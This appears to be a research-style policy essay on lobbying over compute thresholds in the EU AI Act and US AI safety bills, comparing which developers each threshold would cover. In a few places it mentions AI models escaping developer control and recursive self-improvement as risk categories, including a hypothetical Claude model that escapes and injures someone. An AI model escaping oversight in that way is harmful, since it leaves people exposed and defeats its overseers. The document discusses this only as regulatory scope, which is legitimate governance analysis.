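| December 2022, Council position | Systems that could serve a high-risk use must meet requirements to be set later | Most, unless they rule out high-risk uses |
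| June 2023, Parliament position | Duties for every "foundation model" | All |
| November 2023, paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct for foundation models, at first without sanctions | All, very lightly |
| December 2023, final deal | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | All, with the heavier duties at first for two or three companies |

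### Duties for model makers or for their customers

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its provider had to test and document it. This approach didn't work well for language models, which have no single intended use.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, wrote a draft that favored the model makers. Under it, a startup that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have become the legal provider, with all the duties, even though it couldn't inspect GPT-3's training data. France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022 by proposing requirements for general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. The Council's final position that December kept the idea but left the details to a later act, and it exempted developers whose instructions excluded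 all high-risk uses.

Google and Microsoft wanted something close to the Slovenian draft. According to FAUN.dev's *Report details how Big Tech is leaning on EU*, they sought a law that would apply only to those who deployed general-purpose AI in "risky" ways. OpenAI made a similar case in September 2022, according to a June 2023 report in *Time*. It told EU officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways.

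These requests came from companies at or near the front, or in Microsoft's case from the front-runner's main partner, and they fit the self-exemption account well. The duties would have fallen on the companies' own customers and made their products more expensive to use, so a wish to burden rivals explains little here. The companies may also have sincerely believed that the danger depends on how AI is used, since the Commission had started from the same idea. But large technology companies had lobbied the Commission during that first drafting too, so its view isn't entirely independent evidence.

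Most of what the public knows about this lobbying comes from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. They are good evidence of what the companies asked for. DataEthics.eu's summary of the findings, *Corporate Europe*, reports that American companies tried to reduce the requirements for high-risk systems and keep the new concept of "general purpose" out of the law.

The evidence that the lobbying worked is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in February 2023 that the "lobby blitz" had succeeded, because both the Council and Parliament had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. But they may have postponed it because it was difficult. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* repeats the group's count of at least 565 meetings between business interests and members of Parliament. That count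 measures access, and the access didn't get the companies the result they wanted. In June 2023, Parliament adopted the broadest rules on models of any stage in the legislative process.

### Parliament covers every foundation model

The Council settled its position a week after ChatGPT came out, but Parliament had another six months to react. In June 2023 it voted to impose duties on every provider of a foundation model, which it defined roughly as a model trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have had to document their models, register them in an EU database, and assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament set no compute threshold and did not exempt open-weight models, so a university group with a modest open model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

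OpenAI didn't respond to this text like a leader with low compliance costs that wanted to burden its rivals. Such a leader should have liked the text, because it covered every follower. But in May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for licenses, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days. *Time* still judged the outcome a success for OpenAI, because Parliament's requirements for foundation models were lighter than the high-risk requirements OpenAI had feared.

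The reaction of European industry is harder to explain. More than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, argued in an open letter that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Most of these companies would have been deployers, so under the self-exemption account they should have welcomed duties on the model makers. Perhaps they expected to pay for those duties through higher prices, or to lose access to some models. Or they may simply have believed that the text would damage competitiveness.

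### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 the negotiators were leaning towards tiered rules, with stricter duties only for "very capable" foundation models. No European company had such a model. Mistral was six months old, and its only release was a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Germany's Aleph Alpha sold language models to businesses and public authorities, but they were also well behind the best American ones.

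A stricter tier for the most capable models was therefore almost exactly what a follower should want under the rival-burden account, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it. In a paper that November, they opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and how they tested it. The three governments argued that the risks lay in AI's applications, not in the underlying technology.

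Press reports at the time largely attributed the governments' position to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Both companies argued publicly for regulating uses of AI. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a shareholder in the company who had been France's digital minister until 2022. The evidence for the companies' influence is mostly circumstantial, though, and the governments had their own reasons to want a European AI industry.

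Whoever wrote it, the paper would have freed OpenAI and Google from the strict tier along with everybody else. Mistral may have opposed the tier because it expected to end up inside it. Suppose that Mistral foresaw a tier that would cover three rivals immediately and Mistral itself within months. In the model of three developers, its eventual payoff from the tier is 3*g* − *c*, and its payoff from no rule is zero. If it preferred no rule, then

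$$3g-c<0\quad\Rightarrow\quad g<\frac{c}{3}$$

so burdening one rival was worth less to Mistral than a third of its own cost of compliance. This calculation treats a government paper as if it were the company's choice, and it ignores the months in which only the rivals would have been covered. Even so, it is better evidence than most, because a wish to avoid costs and a wish to burden the leaders pointed in opposite directions.

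In February 2024 Mistral released Mistral Large, a closed model, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. Some members of Parliament then asked whether the campaign for a European champion had served an American company. There is no good evidence that the campaign was a front for Microsoft. Both companies stood to gain from lighter obligations on models, so they could have wanted them without coordinating.

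### The 10^25 presumption and its exceptions

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It gave all providers of general-purpose models duties on transparency and copyright, and gave providers of models with systemic risk heavier duties to evaluate their models and reduce risks. The deal kept part of the French, German and Italian idea, since a code of practice would set out how to comply, but it made the duties themselves binding.

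Because the 10^25 figure is only a presumption, a provider whose model exceeds it can argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for the systemic-risk category, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, such as a serious effect on public health that can spread at scale. The wording of Article 51 counts against this reading, since it puts a model in the category if it meets *any* of the listed conditions. But lagging developers have good reason to want the argument to succeed, because a developer that used a lot of compute and got a mediocre model could then try to show that the model can't do much harm.

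The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In the final text, the designation clause refers to the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of inputs and outputs, benchmark results, reach in the EU market (presumed at 10,000 registered business users) and the number of registered end users. An undated earlier draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already had the 10^25 figure and the designation power, but its designation clause didn't mention these criteria.

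Two of these criteria concern reach, and a follower with a popular but ordinary model could score high on them. Others could apply to a specialized scientific model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. Neither the leading chatbot developers nor their closest followers had an obvious commercial reason to ask for that example. The example makes more sense as a response to a particular danger, as the belief account predicts.

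### Which models were above the line

For a language model, a common approximation of training compute is

$$C\approx 6\,N\,D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters that process each token (a word or fragment of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI has used such calculations, hardware records and benchmark scores to identify 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its list runs to mid-2025. The counts for December 2023 below come from matching the models on that list with their announcement dates:

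| Developer | At or above 10^25, December 2023 | At or above 10^25, mid-2025 | Estimated above 10^26, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 8 | 0, with four models lacking an estimate |
| Google | 1 | 6 | 0, with four models lacking an estimate |
| Anthropic | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inflection | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu | 0 | 4 | 0 |
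| Nvidia and Aramco | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The four models of December 2023 were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, all made by American companies. Google had announced Gemini Ultra only days before the deal and hadn't released it yet. Inflection, a startup, had reported training its model with exactly 10^25 FLOP, and the act requires *more* than 10^25, so Inflection-2 may not have counted.

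The threshold therefore separated the American developers from the European ones, as a French or German negotiator might have wished, for only about eleven weeks, until Mistral released Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. To exempt it and still cover GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25), Mistral would have had to choose a threshold of something like 2 × 10^25. Even that threshold would have kept Mistral exempt only until July 2024, when it released Mistral Large 2, with about the same estimated compute as GPT-4.

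A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered no models in December 2023, when the largest on the list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 it would have covered xAI's Grok-3 and perhaps Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose training compute Epoch AI put between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would not have covered Meta's or Mistral's models, and might not have covered OpenAI's or Google's.

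These estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they were above it.

The list does not include DeepSeek's R1, which had shaken OpenAI's confidence in the American lead. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. If the leaders designed the EU's definition to restrain their most threatening competitor, the threshold was too high to do so.

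The number of models above 10^25 has grown since mid-2025 because the leading developers have released several new generations. It is less clear how many exceed 10^26. Crowell & Moring estimated a handful for mid-2026, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic suggests that outsiders may overestimate how much compute the leaders use.

### The 2025 guidelines and Microsoft's requests

The act did not explain how a company could tell whether its model was general-purpose, or whether it became a provider by altering someone else's model. The Commission addressed both questions in its July 2025 guidelines. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the guidelines were partly a response to companies' complaints about the regulatory burden.

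The guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been. The lower threshold therefore covered far more lagging developers than leading ones, though it triggered only the lighter duties.

The one-third rule for companies that modify models was much more lenient. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than most developers have ever used to train a model. If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Nearly all European companies that adapt American or Chinese models use too little compute to meet either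 test. Deployers therefore got what they would want under the self-exemption account, and the original developers took on no extra burden.

On 23 June 2025, while the Commission was drafting the guidelines, Microsoft's German subsidiary asked the German economics ministry for a threshold of 10^26 in a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The paper carries no company name, but its entry in the German lobby register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), gives the sender and date.

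Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold was too blunt and covered models less capable than those the legislators had intended. It wanted the Commission to raise the threshold "in the near term", ideally before the duties took effect that August. Epoch AI had reviewed Microsoft's releases exhaustively and put none above 10^25, so Microsoft was a follower as a developer. But it had also invested heavily in OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

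Microsoft asked to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, even though it had no model above 10^25. The change would save it nothing immediately and would free several competitors, so under the rival-burden account Microsoft should have objected. The simplest explanation is that it wanted to limit its partner's costs and its own future ones. Two months after the request, it released a preview of MAI-1, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

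Several of the paper's other requests would also have reduced Microsoft's exposure:

- Companies should not have to count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data. Microsoft trains its small Phi models largely on such data.
- A cloud platform and a model developer should be able to agree by contract which of them is the provider.
- Capability tests should be an *optional* alternative to compute. A developer could then choose whichever measure left it outside the definition.

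Microsoft did identify a real defect in the draft guidelines, regardless of who would benefit from fixing it. The guidelines would have added the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the base model. If a small firm spent 2 × 10^23 FLOP modifying a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the firm could become the provider of a model with systemic risk after a minor change. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay under the threshold.

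One request does look aimed at a competitor. Microsoft wanted the Commission to state that standard open-source licenses, such as MIT and Apache, meet the act's definition of open source and that the license of Meta's Llama 4 doesn't. The act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, so Meta would have lost an advantage that Microsoft, which releases its Phi models under the MIT license, would have kept. But Microsoft's proposals in the same paper would also have exempted Meta from the much heavier duties for systemic risk, because Epoch AI estimated the training compute of even the largest Llama 4 model at only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On balance, Meta would have been better off with Microsoft's proposals. Open-source advocates with no commercial stake have also made the same point about licenses for years.

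The Commission didn't raise the threshold before August 2025. Microsoft had sent its request directly to a national ministry, and the request is public only because Germany requires lobbyists to file such papers.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl used insider interviews to argue that the drafting process gave large companies privileged access. Their evidence doesn't distinguish leading developers from lagging ones. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so other participants might describe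 the process differently.

All three current leaders signed the code. Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would sign, and when it did, it repeated its worry that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

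Who signed the code is weak evidence that leaders accept the definition of systemic risk and followers resist it. Mistral signed, although it had opposed rules on models two years earlier and trailed the leaders then and now. Signing also didn't require a company to agree with the definition. The act already applied, and a company that stayed out of the code still had to show compliance some other way. Signing could well be easier, particularly for a company that already wrote safety frameworks.

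xAI's choice is more informative. It had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list by a wide margin, so the definition of systemic risk covered it beyond any doubt, and it accepted exactly the chapter that this definition triggers. Its quarrel was with duties that have nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. Meta's refusal fits its open-weight business model better than its rank. But Mistral also released open weights and signed anyway, so business model doesn't explain everything either.

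### The threshold since 2025

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can do this without a new vote on the whole law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period.

France and Germany asked for a new threshold in 2025 because they wanted to spare local firms. Bertuzzi reported that Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and wanted a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Article 52 of the act already provides one, so they presumably wanted a better procedure. Bengio had no European model to protect, so the coalition resembled Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", who support the same regulation for commercial and moral reasons, except that both groups wanted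 a looser rule. A higher threshold also fit the act's own test, since a model with the compute of GPT-4 was no longer close to the most advanced. Epoch AI likewise concluded that a regulator using compute thresholds must either raise them over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models.

The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief national governments in September 2025. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as an item to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

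In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, but left Article 51 unchanged. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of these wider reforms. The law also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so the Commission can no longer use that power to extend the code to companies like Meta that refused to sign.

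The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold by a delegated act since then, and enforcement began with the 2023 figure. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Stan reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their market access.

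The delay has changed who would gain from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2025, that threshold would have exempted Mistral from the presumption but probably still covered Anthropic's largest model. If most of Anthropic's newer frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, it would now exempt them too, and France and Germany would be asking for relief for one of the leading developers as well as for their own companies.

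## Who wanted which compute threshold in the United States

American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The number comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above it and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

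OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic raised little public objection. They had promised the White House that July to test their models and share information about risks. Some venture investors did object, and partners at Andreessen Horowitz organized a letter to Biden arguing that the definition would cover small companies and open-source developers. A threshold of 10^26 covered neither, but the Commerce Department could change that number, and the order's underlying definition mentioned models with tens of billions of parameters, which startups were already training.

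President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had already used the number in a bill of its own.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut the models down promptly. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

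The second test would have covered smaller and smaller models as training methods improved, which alarmed startups. Legislators deleted that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September anyway. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

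The table shows what the main companies and investors said about this bill and the two state laws that followed it. The last column uses Epoch AI's compute estimates from mid-2025.

| Actor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Model above 10^26 by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Supported it | Worried about small firms, then welcomed the signed law | Perhaps |
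| OpenAI | Opposed it | Preferred federal rules, or credit for following the EU code | Welcomed the signed law | Unknown |
| Google | Opposed it | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it unless amended | No prominent position | Unknown |
| Meta | Opposed it | Belonged to the same trade group, then called the signed law a positive step | Co-founded a group that objected strongly | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | No prominent position | No prominent position | Yes |
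| Venture investors | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it | Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulating development | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it | Not developers |

Anthropic and OpenAI were both leaders selling closed models in 2024, but they took different sides on SB 1047. Google and Meta took the same side despite having different business models. Anthropic again took a different side from Google and OpenAI on a later Massachusetts bill. All three are American leaders that keep their best models closed, so neither their competitive position nor their business model can explain the split.

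Musk's support for the bill is the most surprising entry. His company xAI was still behind the leaders in August 2024, but it had just switched on a very large computing cluster in Memphis, where it would train Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Musk must have known that the bill would soon cover xAI, so a wish to avoid compliance can't explain his position. He had warned about AI for a decade, which fits the belief account. He was also suing OpenAI that month, so he may not have minded a law that burdened it.

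The investors' opposition also doesn't easily fit the self-exemption account, since hardly any startup could afford a $100 million training run. But SB 1047 also covered some modified versions of large models, and many startups build on models that Meta and others release. If the law had discouraged Meta from releasing its weights, those startups would have lost a source of free models.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

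Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which required companies to disclose their safety practices but didn't prescribe any. Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented it that July as a measure for the largest AI companies. The legislature then weakened it considerably. An official analysis from September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 significant changes, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns. The most important for the definition and its consequences were:

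| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature only, after a yearly report from a state department |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader | Certain categories count only if they cause harm |
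| Assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

At the $65 billion a year it was on course for in August 2026, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes.

Most of the 13 changes reduced the duties of companies that the law still covered. The higher revenue threshold had little immediate effect on coverage, because few if any companies had both trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and earned between $100 million and $500 million. It would matter more for a lab such as Mistral if its training runs kept growing faster than its sales.

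The most consequential change may have been the loss of the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking. According to an earlier analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), this power was meant to keep the bill responsive to technological change. If the threshold turned out to miss important developers, the state could have fixed it without a new law, whereas now the department can only recommend a change.

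Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. The September analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. Some of these groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. Anthropic is the only frontier developer named in the analysis, and it supported the bill. The opponents were all associations with mixed memberships, so we can't tell from this record which developers wanted the $500 million threshold.

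Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later adopted the same thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz were also funding a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation doesn't strictly represent OpenAI's position, but it makes the company's support for the act harder to trust.

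According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), California still has choices to make as it puts SB 53 into effect, including which companies the law should cover. The people who work on such questions also move between governments, research groups and the companies. Two contributors to that guide have since taken jobs at leading developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. Ball had earlier warned about fixed thresholds reaching small firms.

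### The FRONTIER Act

Congress took up the question in June 2026 with a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

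Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Scott Franklin of Florida, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

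A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that this includes substantial modifications after the original run. The bill then sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including affiliates:

- A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI.
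- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the very large developers would have to hire licensed independent verifiers to assess them continuously. The Commerce Department could also adjust the thresholds by regulation, a power much like the one California's attorney general lost.

The spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test does not. If a laboratory has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, spent $2 billion on AI and sold $100 million of services a year, it has only the lighter duties in California but would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The federal tiers are therefore stricter than California's for well-funded followers with few customers. They are also stricter for a rich company like Meta than the June draft's list of four names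 might suggest, because Meta would be in the top tier as soon as it trained a model above the threshold.

Company positions on this bill are less clear than on the state laws. In September, OpenAI asked for broadly similar mandatory national rules, while Anthropic was circulating its own draft. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill would set a federal floor and add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful successors. The July bill would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, whereas a floor normally leaves states free to be stricter.

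### Anthropic's draft and the threshold of 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft, which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This is the same as the EU's threshold and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Two groups criticized the draft for nearly opposite reasons.

The next day David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces part of his post, describes this as a warning about startups far below 10^25. But Sacks was writing about what would happen eventually, and a threshold can't cover companies that stay below it.

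Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers because they can't absorb the costs as easily as well-funded laboratories. According to the article, leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, which is about 100 times the proposed threshold.

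There is some evidence for this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10^26. Training also gets cheaper. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million now and the price of compute falls by a third each year, the same run will cost about $4 million in five years, which many startups could afford.

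But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Most AI startups use or adapt other companies' models and will never train one from scratch at this scale. Kumar and Manning also count models rather than companies, and a few companies release many models each. The draft's threshold applied only to large developers, so a startup would have to exceed both the size test and the compute threshold to be covered. Whether the bill would reach startups therefore depends at least as much on how the size test changes over time as on the compute threshold.

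Safety advocates complained about the duties instead. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's.

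The numbers match, but they have very different functions. In California, a company has to assess and write about a possible disaster of that size. In Anthropic's draft, the government must prove a possible disaster of at least that size before it can stop a model. Under that draft, the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to help someone kill 40 people, or one expected to cause $800 million in damage. Copying a definition of harm from a disclosure law into a law about emergency powers makes the second law much weaker.

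Hashim reported two further objections to the blocking procedure. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that evaluators without licenses would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim still thought the draft handled security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

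An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put proposals Anthropic had published months earlier into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas about slowing frontier AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a circulated draft works as an opening bid, so Anthropic seemed willing to accept a weak law.

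Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right. A law can cover too many developers and demand too little of them.

### Most Claude models were below the existing threshold

Kaplan's disclosure on 4 December changed what the argument over 10^25 was about, because it meant that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold in all three state laws. Outsiders had less reason to expect this because Anthropic had implied that its training runs would soon grow. In early 2025, the company told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

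Some of them were. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, exceeded 10^26, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. An estimate in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10^27. It assumes a cluster of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a similar number of operations from Amazon's chips, running at 40% of its maximum speed for three months:

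$$4\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 0.4\times 7.9\times10^{6}\ \text{s}\approx 1.3\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The estimate of Mythos's training compute relies on guesses about the length of the run and the size of the cluster, and outsiders' estimates for Anthropic have tended to be too high. But this estimate would have to be 13 times too high for the true figure to fall below 10^26 operations.

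If these guesses are right, Anthropic's largest models make it a frontier developer under the state laws, but the laws' model-specific duties don't apply to most of its products. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models and only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP escaped Anthropic's control and injured someone, this rule wouldn't require Anthropic to tell the state.

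The equivalence test that legislators deleted from SB 1047 would have dealt with this problem. It would have covered any model that performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could in 2024, and Anthropic's best models of 2026 surely do. The startups were also right about the test, because by now it would cover many models from lagging developers too.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. The largest training runs used about 100 times as much compute as the 10^25 threshold, but many of the models he presumably considered true frontier models used less than ten times as much.

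### What each threshold would cover

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models is the best public source for counting which developers would be covered. The table below applies the three thresholds to the list's 12 developers, first without and then with California's $500 million revenue line, using 2025 revenue. The last column is a rough judgment based on the disclosures and guesses about Anthropic.

| Compute threshold | Developers above it | Developers above it with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic's 2026 models |
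|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 12 | 9 | Probably most |
| 10^26 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Only the largest |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | Perhaps Mythos |

Only xAI was certainly above 10^26 operations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have been too, given the range of estimates. Adding a $500 million revenue threshold wouldn't change which of these four companies are covered, because all of them are far above it when their affiliates' revenue is included.

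At the 10^25 threshold, the revenue requirement excludes Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu. It still covers Nvidia and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which has trained a large model but is not generally seen as an AI leader. It would also cover Meta, ByteDance and Huawei. Adding a revenue requirement to the lower threshold therefore exempts independent lagging developers but not those that are part of rich companies.

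A threshold of 10^27 would have covered no models in mid-2025 and might cover only a few at the end of 2026. It is the natural choice for regulating only the largest training runs. But Anthropic could probably keep releasing very capable models below it, so it would miss even more frontier models than 10^26 does.

These counts come from a public list of models that is more than a year old, and several of the developers have trained larger models since. Companies outside the United States may also do little business that an American regulator could oversee. The counts are more useful for comparing the thresholds than for estimating how many developers each would cover today.

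### Why Anthropic might want the lower threshold

Anthropic has said that a threshold of 10^25 would burden it more than most developers. This is plausible if we count the number of models covered, since the change would add most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, while companies whose best models already exceed 10^26 would have fewer to add.

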